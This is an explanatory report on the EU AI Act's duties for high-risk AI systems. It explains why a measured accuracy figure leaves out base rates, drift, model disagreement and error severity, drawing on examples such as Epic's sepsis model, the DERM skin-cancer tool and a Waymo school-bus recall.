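# Safeguards for high-risk AI beyond measured accuracy

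## What high-risk AI is and what the law requires of it

High-risk AI is a legal category in the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. It covers AI systems whose use can seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software that scores loan applicants, sorts CVs or helps steer a surgical robot. The Act allows companies to sell these systems and public bodies to use them, as long as both meet a list of duties. Accuracy and human oversight are covered by separate articles, so a company whose system gets an excellent test result has met at most part of its duties.

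### A flagged claimant

Suppose a public agency pays housing benefit to 10,000 people. It buys a fraud-detection model from a software company, and every month the model scores each claim for how closely it resembles past fraud. One claimant, who has changed working hours three times since the spring, gets a high score, and the model flags the file. In response, a caseworker opens an investigation and suspends the benefit.

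The score and the flag are the system's output. The caseworker's choice to investigate and suspend is the decision. The stopped payment is the action, which leaves the claimant short of rent. An agency could also connect the model directly to its payment system, so that a flag would stop the payment without a human decision.

The Act divides responsibility between the two organisations. The software company is the provider. *Article 26*, an annotated copy of the law on artificialintelligenceact.eu, defines a provider as a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or free. The agency is the deployer, which the Act, as quoted by the law firm Taylor Wessing, defines as anyone "using an AI system under its authority" outside personal, non-professional activity.

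An agency that builds and uses its own model is both provider and deployer. An agency can also become a provider unintentionally if it buys a general data-analysis tool and uses it for fraud scoring, because under Article 25 of the AI Act whoever gives a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, then requires the original vendor to give the agency documentation, information about known failure modes and reasonable technical access. The vendor is exempt if it clearly specified that its product must not be changed into a high-risk system.

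If the claimant did nothing wrong, the flag is a false positive. A false negative is a case the model wrongly misses, here a fraudulent claim. False positives harm honest claimants, while false negatives cost the public money.

How much to trust a flag depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common fraud is among the claims the agency checks. If 1% of the 10,000 claims are fraudulent, and the model catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones, it flags 90 fraudulent claims and 495 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags are right. In a programme where 20% of 10,000 claims are fraudulent, the same model with the same error rates would flag 1,800 fraudulent claims and 400 honest ones, and about 82% of its flags would be right. A caseworker who does not know the base rate cannot tell which of these situations applies.

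### Two routes into the high-risk class

Article 6 of the Act sets out two ways for a system to count as high-risk, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain both.

One way an AI system can be high-risk under the EU AI Act is through product safety law. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of one, and that law requires a third-party conformity assessment, which is a check, involving an outside body, that the product meets the legal requirements. The Commission's standard example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

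The July 2026 amendment tightened the meaning of "safety component". A component now counts if it is intended to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance does not count. In a lift, for example, software that detects a person in the doorway and holds the doors open is a safety component. Software that assigns cars to floors to shorten waiting times is performance optimisation, so it is normally excluded. But if a fault in it could send a car off with its doors open, it is also a safety component under the new Article 6(1b), regardless of the provider's intended purpose.

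The European Union has moved factory robots and other machines, perhaps the most obvious case of AI that can injure someone, to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act does not apply directly. The Commission must instead write matching requirements into the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. For the other product laws, the Commission may limit individual AI Act duties where the product law already gives equal or better protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify where.

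The benefit-fraud model qualifies as high-risk by the other route, Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives exam scoring, CV sorting and credit scoring as examples. The entry on public benefits covers systems that authorities use to assess eligibility, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim a benefit. The Act's exception for fraud detection applies only to the entry on credit scoring, not to the one on benefits. Article 6(3) also exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, but never those that profile people. Because this model profiles people, it remains high-risk even though a caseworker reviews each flag.

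### The provider's duties: Articles 9 to 15

The requirements for the system itself fill seven articles.

- Article 9, risk management: the provider must run a continuous process, over the system's whole life, that identifies risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and takes measures against them.
- Article 10, data: the provider must train and test the system on data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as complete and free of errors as possible for the purpose, and must examine them for bias.
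- Article 11, technical documentation: before the system goes on the market, the provider must set down how it works and how it meets the requirements, in enough detail for an authority to check.
- Article 12, record-keeping: the system must be able to log events automatically for as long as it exists.
- Article 13, transparency: the provider must make the system clear enough for deployers to interpret its output, and must supply instructions that cover its accuracy and its known limits.
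- Article 14, human oversight: the provider must design the system so that people can effectively oversee it in use, which includes the power to override or stop it.
- Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity: the system must reach an "appropriate" level of each, a word whose meaning depends on what the system is for, and must perform consistently throughout its life.

In Article 15, "accuracy" means how well a system does the task its provider designed it for, which is broader than the statistical meaning, the share of outputs that are correct.

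Little of Articles 8 to 15 concerns the AI's behaviour. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) split these articles into 111 statements and discarded those that put no real obligation on anyone building or using a system, which left 87. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research then sorted the 87 into those that address a source of risk specific to AI, those that require a process, and those that require a document. A typical documentation duty is the rule that the instructions must include the provider's contact details. Only a minority fell into the AI-specific group. A count of clauses is a crude measure of weight, since one sentence of Article 15 can require more work from a provider than a dozen rules about paperwork, and four lawyers might have sorted the clauses differently. Still, a provider cannot meet most of the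 87 obligations with a test score, because they require it to keep records or run a process.

### Residual risk

Article 9 allows some residual risk, which is the risk that remains after protective measures are applied. Article 9(5), in the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires this risk to be acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. Both tests matter because several hazards may each look tolerable but together pose an unacceptable risk.

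The Act also sets an order for the measures. A provider must first design out risks as far as is technically feasible, then control those it cannot remove, and then give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

One hazard is that an honest claimant loses rent money because of a false flag. To reduce it, the software company could remove the number of changes in working hours from the model's inputs, if testing shows that this input mostly flags people with unstable jobs. It could design the product so that payments continue until a caseworker has checked the file. It could also warn in the instructions that, at a base rate of 1%, most flags will be wrong. The residual risk is that some honest people will still go through an investigation.

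The Act gives no number for deciding whether it is acceptable. The provider makes that judgement first, and a market surveillance authority can challenge it later. In most Annex III areas, no outside body reviews the judgement before the system goes on sale. According to the recitals to the July amendment, outside assessment of Annex III systems currently concerns only biometric ones, such as face recognition.

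Human oversight is part of this calculation. VDE's *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from the German electrotechnical association, describes oversight as an external risk control that the provider must implement and verify within its risk management. A provider may therefore count the caseworker's review as a control that reduces the risk. If caseworkers accept most flags without properly checking them, the residual risk is higher than the provider recorded in the file, and the model's accuracy figure would not reveal the difference.

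Article 9(3) limits the provider's responsibility to risks that it can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. If an agency gives each caseworker ninety seconds per file, for example, the provider may have little power to reduce the resulting risk.

### The deployer's duties: Article 26

The deployer is largely responsible for that kind of risk. Article 26 requires the agency to use the system in line with the provider's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*). Giving those people ninety seconds per file would be hard to reconcile with the requirement to support them.

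The agency must also ensure that the input data are relevant and sufficiently representative, to the extent that it controls them. This duty is easy to overlook. A model that did well in the provider's tests will flag the wrong people if the agency gives it year-old income records, and the agency is then at fault.

Once the system is running, the agency must monitor it. If the agency has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. As a public authority, it must also register its use of the system, and it may not use a system that lacks a required entry in the EU database. Before using high-risk AI in the workplace, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives, according to the European Commission's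 *Article 26* page.

Article 26 requires a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, to tell those people it is doing so. Article 27 also requires public bodies to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it.

### When the duties begin

As of early December 2026, the duties in Articles 9 to 15 and Article 26 do not yet bind anyone. They were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2027 to Annex I systems. The European Union moved these dates to 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. Guides from before July 2026, and some later ones, still give the old dates. The legislators say in the recitals that they delayed the duties because technical standards and national enforcement authorities were not in place on time.

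If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to it only if its design later changes significantly. Further units of the same type and model share this exemption. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design never changes. If the benefit agency starts using its fraud model in 2026 and never alters the design, both the agency and the software company still have to meet that deadline. A bank with an equally old, unaltered credit-scoring model has no such deadline.

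### Harmonised standards

Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and Article 14 effective oversight, but both terms are too vague for an engineer to build to. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the detail. According to the European Ombudsman, the Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation for a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities must start by assuming that it meets the law. The standards are voluntary, and a provider may prove compliance in another way, though this usually takes more effort.

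In its 2025 request for the AI standards, the European Commission limits the presumption of conformity to the requirements "covered by those standards or parts thereof". A provider that follows a standard on accuracy would therefore not be presumed to meet the requirements on oversight.

These standards are late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, for them in May 2023. The two organisations missed the original deadline of April 2025. The briefing gives the next deadline as August 2025, but slides from the Council of the EU give August 2026, which is more plausible because the request was renewed in June 2025. Both dates have passed. In October 2025 the two organisations agreed to let a draft skip the final vote if it wins approval at the enquiry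 stage, when national members and others comment on it, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Comments from the enquiry are then left for the next version, so a first edition may be published with known objections unresolved.

Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, records that one standard, EN 18286, took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) presents it as a framework for AI governance. It covers the provider's quality management system, the internal organisation that Article 17 requires. It does not settle how accurate a system must be or how people should oversee it.

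The drafts on those two subjects have changed numbers, which makes older guides confusing. In February 2026 VDE still described prEN 18229-1 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard) as covering logging, transparency and human oversight, and prEN 18229-2 as covering accuracy and robustness. The committee has since divided the material into five parts. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, lists oversight as Part 3. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the entry for that part from the German standards institute DIN, shows a published draft whose public enquiry in Germany ran until 7 October 2026. Accuracy is now Part 4 and robustness Part 5, and DIN dates the start of both projects to 4 August 2026.

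| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | prEN 18228 | Draft in enquiry from May 2026 |
| Logging (Article 12) | prEN 18229-1 | Draft in enquiry from May 2026 |
| Transparency (Article 13) | prEN 18229-2 | Draft edition with the date January 2027 |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | prEN 18229-3 | German public enquiry closed 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy (Article 15) | prEN 18229-4 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
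| Robustness (Article 15) | prEN 18229-5 | Project began 4 August 2026 |
| Quality management (Article 17) | EN 18286 | In effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October 2026 |

The standard for accuracy, the property that providers are most used to measuring, is therefore behind the one for oversight. The committee has sixteen months from the start of the accuracy project until the Annex III duties apply, though it can presumably reuse material from the old Part 2. Even the finished standard may not give providers a target to meet. According to the summary on StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* page, Part 4 will provide concepts, requirements and guidance that are "not specific to any particular sector", so it is unlikely to set a limit on how many honest claimants the software company's fraud model may flag.

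## What a measured accuracy figure leaves out

A fraud model that gives the right answer on 950 of 1,000 test claims has a statistical accuracy of 95%. In the AI Act's broader sense, accuracy depends on how well the model does its intended task, which the 95% figure does not settle. In its 2025 request for standards, the European Commission treats statistical accuracy as only "one of several possible metrics". It wants standards under which providers choose and declare their metrics in light of the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

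The fraud model is meant to point caseworkers to fraudulent claims without getting large numbers of honest people investigated, and a model can be 95% accurate but still do this badly.

### Four choices behind a score

*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) identifies four choices that developers make in any evaluation: which metrics to use, how to balance them, how to measure them, and what score is good enough. Each choice is partly technical but also involves a judgement about which errors matter. The paper's running example is software that checks pictures of moles for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

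As a metric, statistical accuracy gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, although a missed melanoma can be fatal and a false alarm usually leads to an appointment and some worry. Tuning the software to miss fewer melanomas will normally send more healthy people to a dermatologist, so the developer has to decide how many extra visits one caught melanoma is worth. The developer must also decide whose skin the test images should show and which cameras should take them.

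How accurate software needs to be depends on what it is used for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues argue that software that replaces a dermatologist's check-ups would have to outperform dermatologists, while software that only supplements visits to a general practitioner might be acceptable with lower accuracy. Even "as good as a human" is vague, since it could mean the average dermatologist or the best one.

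The example begins with DERM, a real tool made by the British company Skin Analytics, which claimed "99.8% accuracy". The Associated Press' *AI skin cancer detection app claims 99.8% accuracy rate* (2025) described the figure as accuracy "in ruling out cancer". Health Tech Digital describes it more narrowly as DERM's negative predictive value for melanoma, which means that about 998 of every 1,000 lesions DERM clears of melanoma are not melanoma. The figure covers only one type of skin cancer and does not show how many healthy people DERM sends on to a specialist.

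An accuracy figure also needs a baseline. Only 6% of urgent referrals for suspected skin cancer turn out to be cancer, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025), an evaluation by NICE, which advises Britain's National Health Service on treatments and devices. A rule that cleared every patient would therefore be right 94% of the time, and more often if it only had to rule out melanoma. Health Tech Digital gives a figure of 98.9% for dermatologists who see patients in person. If both groups of patients had similar rates of melanoma, DERM would miss two melanomas per 1,000 all-clears and the dermatologists would miss eleven. That would be a good result for DERM, but readers couldn't work it out from the headline alone.

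### Precision, recall and the base rate

Most metrics for a yes-or-no test are ratios of four counts: true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives a real example using ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, so that surgeons can choose between advanced and conservative surgery. Of 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour. At the commonly recommended cut-off of 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 of the 460 benign ones.

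Suppose a fraud model screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1% commit fraud. It flags 95% of the fraudsters (9,500 of 10,000) and clears 95% of the honest people (940,500 of 990,000). It therefore misses 500 fraudsters and flags 49,500 honest people.

| Metric | What it measures | ADNEX (49% malignant) | Fraud model (1% fraud) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all outputs that are right | 79% | 95% |
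| Recall, or sensitivity | Share of real cases that the model flags | 95% | 95% |
| Specificity | Share of non-cases that the model clears | 64% | 95% |
| Precision, or positive predictive value | Share of flags that are right | 72% | 16% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of all-clears that are right | 94% | 99.95% |

The fraud model equals or beats ADNEX on every measure except precision, which is only 16%, so 84% of the people it flags are honest. As in the housing benefit example, this is because the base rate is low, with 99 honest people for every fraudster.

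If 1% of people commit fraud, a model that flags nobody is 99% accurate. It scores higher than a model with 95% accuracy but catches no fraud. A test can even find every case and still have lower accuracy than one that finds none. Davenport, in *Natural Language Processing, Standardisation, and the EU AI Act*, imagines a cancer that affects 1% of people and a test that catches every case but also flags 2% of the healthy. This test is wrong for 1.98% of people, while a test that always answers "no cancer" is wrong for only 1%.

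Many models give a score instead of a yes or no, and developers often grade the scores with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen real case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. ADNEX has an AUROC of 0.91, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

AUROC depends only on the order of a model's scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC unchanged but put even women at extremely high risk below the cut-off for advanced surgery. In their view, no AUROC is high enough to make a model "useful", because the measure ignores the consequences of errors.

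A model can have a high AUROC but low precision. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested software that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, a large American maker of hospital record software, sells the model, and 731 hospitals were using this version in August 2025. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems, its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged visits involved sepsis.

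The system with the best AUROC did not have the best precision. MetroHealth in Cleveland had an AUROC of 0.92, but only 20% of its flags were right. Oregon Health & Science University had an AUROC of 0.85, but its precision was higher, at 26%, because sepsis was more than three times as common among its visits.

An accuracy figure also depends on whether it counts patient visits or individual scores. The software rescores each patient every 15 minutes, and a vendor could truthfully quote a figure for either. At Emory Healthcare in Georgia, 25% of flagged visits involved sepsis at some point, but sepsis followed within four hours for only 4% of the individual scores above the threshold.

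### Test data and actual use

A test score measures how well a system performs on the cases in the test set. It predicts how well the system will perform in use only if those cases resemble the people and conditions it will encounter.

Developers often use stratified sampling, which keeps the proportions of characteristics such as sex or diagnosis the same in the test set as in the full dataset. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain that this gets difficult with several characteristics at once. A test set can have the right share of women and the right share of black patients, but so few black women that the accuracy measured for them means little. Developers can also estimate a score's uncertainty by bootstrapping, which involves drawing many alternative test sets from the same data and measuring how much the score varies. This accounts for chance in which cases were drawn, but it cannot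 make up for people who are missing from the data.

The evidence on DERM comes mostly from people with white skin, so NICE requires a healthcare professional to review the cases of people with black or brown skin. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* says that results for these patients look similar so far, but are based on fewer cases. The review is therefore required because the evidence is limited, rather than because error rates are known to differ between groups.

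Performance can also vary between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the first version of Epic's model had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.83 in outside researchers' tests, so at worst it ranked patients worse than chance. One possible reason, according to Wong and colleagues, is that the model used antibiotics as an input. Doctors who give antibiotics usually suspect an infection already, so the model could score well by picking up on that suspicion. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* also found that several of Epic's tools had lower and more variable AUROCs in outside tests than in the company's own reports.

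Epic let hospitals fine-tune the second version of its sepsis model on their own patients, and it beat the first at all four health systems. But the score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer of its cases.

*Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of 75 studies of AI for sepsis patients in intensive care, found external validation in only 27 of them and prospective evidence in only three.

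A measured accuracy figure can exclude some cases. On Epic's advice, Wong and colleagues left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because early scores without one vary too much. This excluded 9.8% to 30.1% of sepsis visits, depending on the site. Michigan had the highest share, so its 60% recall applies to only about 70% of its sepsis visits.

A score also depends on what the testers count as the right answer. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran the second version of Epic's model on 198,494 visits in the Mass General Brigham hospitals and graded it against three established definitions of sepsis. For the same model and patients, the AUROC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the one most common in research and 0.85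 under the one for public health surveillance. The number of visits counted as sepsis ranged from 2,366 to 5,832, depending on the definition.

A benefit agency's records show only the fraud that investigators proved, so a fraudster whom nobody caught appears in the test data as an honest claimant. If a fraud-detection model flags that person, the flag counts as an error in the test.

### Drift

Drift is a change in the data or the world after testing that makes measured performance out of date, even if the test was representative. It can affect a system whose code never changes. DERM uses a fixed algorithm, but NICE still makes regular monitoring of its performance a condition of use.

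Suppose the government asks benefit claimants to report their working hours every month instead of once a year. Honest people now report many more changes, which the fraud model associates with fraud. If the share of honest people it clears drops from 95% to 90%, the number of false flags doubles to 99,000 and precision falls from 16% to 9%. Accuracy drops to about 90%, but the figure in the sales brochure is still 95%.

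An agency that tracks only accuracy may not notice the problem. Suppose instead that fraud falls from 1% to 0.5% of the population while the model's error rates stay the same. The model is still exactly 95% accurate, but again only 9% of its flags are right.

Drift is not inevitable. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the sepsis model's performance every week from March to August 2024 and detected no drift. This does not guarantee that performance will hold the next year, when a hospital's laboratory tests or mix of patients may change.

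A single test before launch cannot show that a system will perform consistently throughout its life, as Article 15 and Recital 74 of the AI Act call for. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) argue that robustness, which the Act requires alongside accuracy, depends on which aspects of performance one has in mind, and so is not a fixed property of a system.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

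Two models can have the same accuracy but make their mistakes on different people, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose the software company trains its fraud model twice, and each version is 95% accurate and wrongly flags 49,500 honest people. The two groups could be nearly identical or not overlap at all. Where they differ, whether an honest claimant is investigated depends on which version the company happened to ship.

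Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured this on medical images. They used five datasets, including blood cells, chest X-rays and breast ultrasounds, and four types of neural network. For each combination they trained 50 models that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer, for a total of 1,000 models in the main experiments. They trained 500 more to study the effect of model size.

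The models in each group of 50 were statistically indistinguishable, with two exceptions among the 1,000. Yet they often disagreed about individual patients, so a random number chosen before training could change some patients' diagnoses. Different models gave different diagnoses for 1.2% of blood cell images in the most stable combination, and for 50% of images in the least stable, a network for breast ultrasounds.

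Lockfisch and colleagues count an image as unstable if even one of the 50 models gives a different result, so the share of patients with a truly even split is smaller than 50%. Models that could not be told apart may also have differed in quality. Within one ultrasound group, measured accuracy varied by up to 16%, and a larger test set might have shown that some of those models really were worse. A developer with only the small test set would still have had no sound basis for choosing between them.

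More accurate models disagree less because they make fewer errors. With a larger network, average accuracy on the breast ultrasounds rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all models agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On the X-rays, the larger network was no more accurate, and stability hardly changed overall, though different patients were affected. Agreement does not prove that a diagnosis is right, because all 50 models made the same mistake on some images.

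In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues argue that providers should report when models of similar accuracy disagree about a person. Annex IV of the Act requires technical documentation to include accuracy for the "specific persons" on whom the provider intends the system to be used, and a single overall percentage does not supply this. They propose a conflict ratio, for which a provider trains many models of similar accuracy and calculates the share that disagrees with the majority about a given person. If 40 of 100 models would flag a claimant and 60 would not, the ratio is 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, when the models split evenly.

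Frohnapfel and colleagues' reading of the law is open to dispute. The full phrase in Annex IV is "specific persons or groups of persons", and a provider writing its documentation cannot know which individuals an agency will later score. They acknowledge this difficulty and present the conflict ratio as one possible way to comply. The ratio also depends on how broadly one defines "similar accuracy". In a test on American employment data, they included models up to ten percentage points less accurate than the best one, whose accuracy was about 78%. A claimant has less reason to complain if the model that would have decided differently is much less accurate.

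### How far better metrics would help

A developer might answer that this only argues against crude metrics, and that good ones would solve the problem. Much of that is right. Van Calster and colleagues compared 32 performance measures for medical models and warned against 15 of them, including accuracy at most thresholds. They recommend reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility, and a plot of the predicted probabilities for people with and without the condition.

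Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. If a model gives 100 people a 20% risk, about 20 of them should turn out to have the condition. ADNEX had a good AUROC but was poorly calibrated in the test group, where there were 23% more malignant tumours than it predicted. When the researchers corrected its probabilities, calibration improved but accuracy at the 10% threshold got worse, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the correction.

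Other gaps can be closed in much the same way. Reporting precision at the expected base rate would have immediately revealed the fraud model's weakness. Testing a system at the hospital or agency that will use it reveals a poor fit with local data, and repeating the tests can detect drift. Retraining a model a few hundred times shows roughly how arbitrary its individual outputs are. These checks require money and data, but no new theory.

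The weight of each error is a different matter. Net benefit, the utility measure that Van Calster and colleagues discuss most, makes the weight explicit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ people) − weight × (false positives ÷ people)

The weight is the harm of one false positive divided by the benefit of one true positive. A 10% cut-off for ADNEX implies a weight of one ninth, because surgeons who use it accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one that a patient needs. At this cut-off, ADNEX has a net benefit of 0.44. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.43, so at this weight a model with an AUROC of 0.91 is only slightly better than no model.

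Doctors could agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about when to operate, because data cannot determine how many unnecessary operations are acceptable for each necessary one. When clinicians from different countries discussed the cut-off for the ADNEX model, their answers ranged from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who uses a 5% cut-off accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one, while a surgeon who uses 40% accepts 1.5.

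The fraud model is even more sensitive. If the agency decides that investigating an honest person does one ninth as much harm as catching a fraudster does good, the model's net benefit is 0.004, slightly better than the zero from flagging nobody. If the agency thinks the harm is one quarter as large as the good, net benefit falls to about −0.003 and the agency would do better to switch the model off. The model breaks even when the harm is about 0.19 times the good. No test can determine whether the harm to an honest claimant, such as lost rent money, is above or below that level.

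Some people would reject any such weight. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that it assumes a patient's death can be traded against the efficiency of a health service, which is ethically controversial. Net benefit is also a total over everyone, so it is the same whether the false flags fall on people at random or mostly on those with unstable jobs. A conflict ratio can show that an investigation depended on chance, but someone still has to decide how much chance is tolerable.

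Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the harmonised standards to leave these judgements largely to providers. But Annex IV requires providers to justify their choice of metrics in the technical documentation. If the software company reports 95% accuracy for its fraud model and omits the 16% precision, it will have to explain why in that documentation, which a market surveillance authority can read.

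## How errors cause harm to health and safety

A wrong fraud flag costs an honest claimant rent money only if the agency acts on it. Similarly, when software that drives a car or warns of an illness gives a wrong output, whether it injures anyone depends on what the machine and the people around it do next, and partly on luck, none of which an accuracy figure measures.

### From a wrong output to an injury

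IEC 61508, the International Electrotechnical Commission's general standard for electronic and programmable safety systems, defines error, failure, hazard and harm separately. An error is a difference between the value a system computes and the correct value. A failure occurs when a system stops performing a required function or performs it incorrectly. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Harm is injury, or damage to health, property or the environment.

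A defect in the driverless taxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, shows how the four connect. In Texas and other US states, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for such buses but drove on too early. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, the software could wrongly classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way.

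The error was the wrong conclusion, and the failure was driving on. The hazard was a moving car next to a bus that children were boarding or leaving. According to Waymo, no collision followed, so there was no harm.

Errors and harm can also occur separately. If a car's software mistakes a parked van for a lorry but steers around it safely, the error causes no harm. A correct sepsis warning that no nurse reads leaves the patient as badly off as no warning would.

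Engineers can break the chain from error to injury at several points. Better training data may prevent the error. A check between output and action can stop the error from taking effect. Part of Waymo's repair worked at this stage, since the new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way for other vehicles over staying stopped for a school bus. If the car moves anyway, collision avoidance may still keep it from hitting anyone. Waymo noted that the sensors that detect pedestrians kept working while its cars passed the buses. If the car does hit someone, low speed makes the injury less severe.

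Each of these barriers can fail too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigation board, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after Waymo had installed the repair. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, but nobody was hurt.

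Suppose the software makes this kind of error at one in 1,000 stopped buses, a remote assistant catches 90% of the errors, and collision avoidance prevents contact in 99% of the remaining cases. A car would then hit someone about once in a million encounters with a stopped bus. But this estimate assumes that the barriers fail independently. If low sun hides the stop arm from the car's cameras, it may also hide it from an assistant watching video from those cameras, and the true risk would be higher.

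### Expected harm

To compare two systems, one needs to know how often each type of error occurs and how much damage it does:

expected harm = sum over error types of (frequency × severity)

Severity here is the average harm per error, including the errors that someone catches in time.

Suppose an ambulance service is choosing between two systems to sort the 100,000 calls it receives each year, of which 2,000 are emergencies. A missed emergency does 100 units of harm on average, and a false alarm, which sends an ambulance to someone who doesn't need one, does one unit.

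| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed emergencies | 600 | 40 |
| False alarms | 2,400 | 7,960 |
| Statistical accuracy | 97% | 92% |
| Expected harm | 62,400 | 11,960 |

System A makes fewer than half as many errors as System B but does about five times as much harm, because 600 of its errors are missed emergencies. System B does less harm as long as a missed emergency is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the result does not depend much on the assumed ratio of 100. A safeguard might narrow the gap. If nurses called back everyone System A turned away and caught half of the missed emergencies, its expected harm would fall to 32,400, still well above System B's.

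The formula treats the harm of each false alarm as fixed, but System B would send out 9,920 ambulances a year and System A only 3,800. If System B left no ambulance free, a false alarm could delay help for someone having a heart attack, and its severity would be far more than one unit. The formula also gives the same total for 1,000 minor injuries as for one disaster 1,000 times as bad, although a hospital or regulator may have good reasons to take more care over the disaster.

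### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of American hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's sepsis model when University of Michigan researchers published an external validation of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2021. They applied the model to the records of 27,697 patients, who had 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays.

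Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63. At a score threshold within the range Epic recommended, it flagged 6,971 hospital stays, of which about 840 involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, 67% of the total.

The harm from these errors depended on whether doctors recognised sepsis without an alert. Those who did could treat the patient in time, so many of the 1,709 misses may have caused no harm. For the same reason, many of the correct alerts were of little use. Only 183 of them concerned patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one in every 38 alerts. The remaining alerts took up staff time and could have led doctors to ignore the useful ones.

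Data from other hospitals gave similar results. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies of the model, covering 922,754 patients or stays, and found an AUROC of 0.65, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own studies.

Epic released an improved second version in 2022. Wong and colleagues found that, with recall at 60% for both versions, 13% to 26% of the second version's flags were correct, compared with 7% to 14% of the first's.

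Wong and colleagues also checked whether the new version warned of sepsis before doctors suspected it. They took a doctor's first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a body fluid culture as the sign of suspicion. For the patients the model flagged correctly, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order, depending on the health system. That is long enough to matter, because early treatment of sepsis saves lives. However, they did not test whether more patients survived. They recommend that hospitals validate the model on their own patients and silence repeat alerts, for example for eight hours after the first. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

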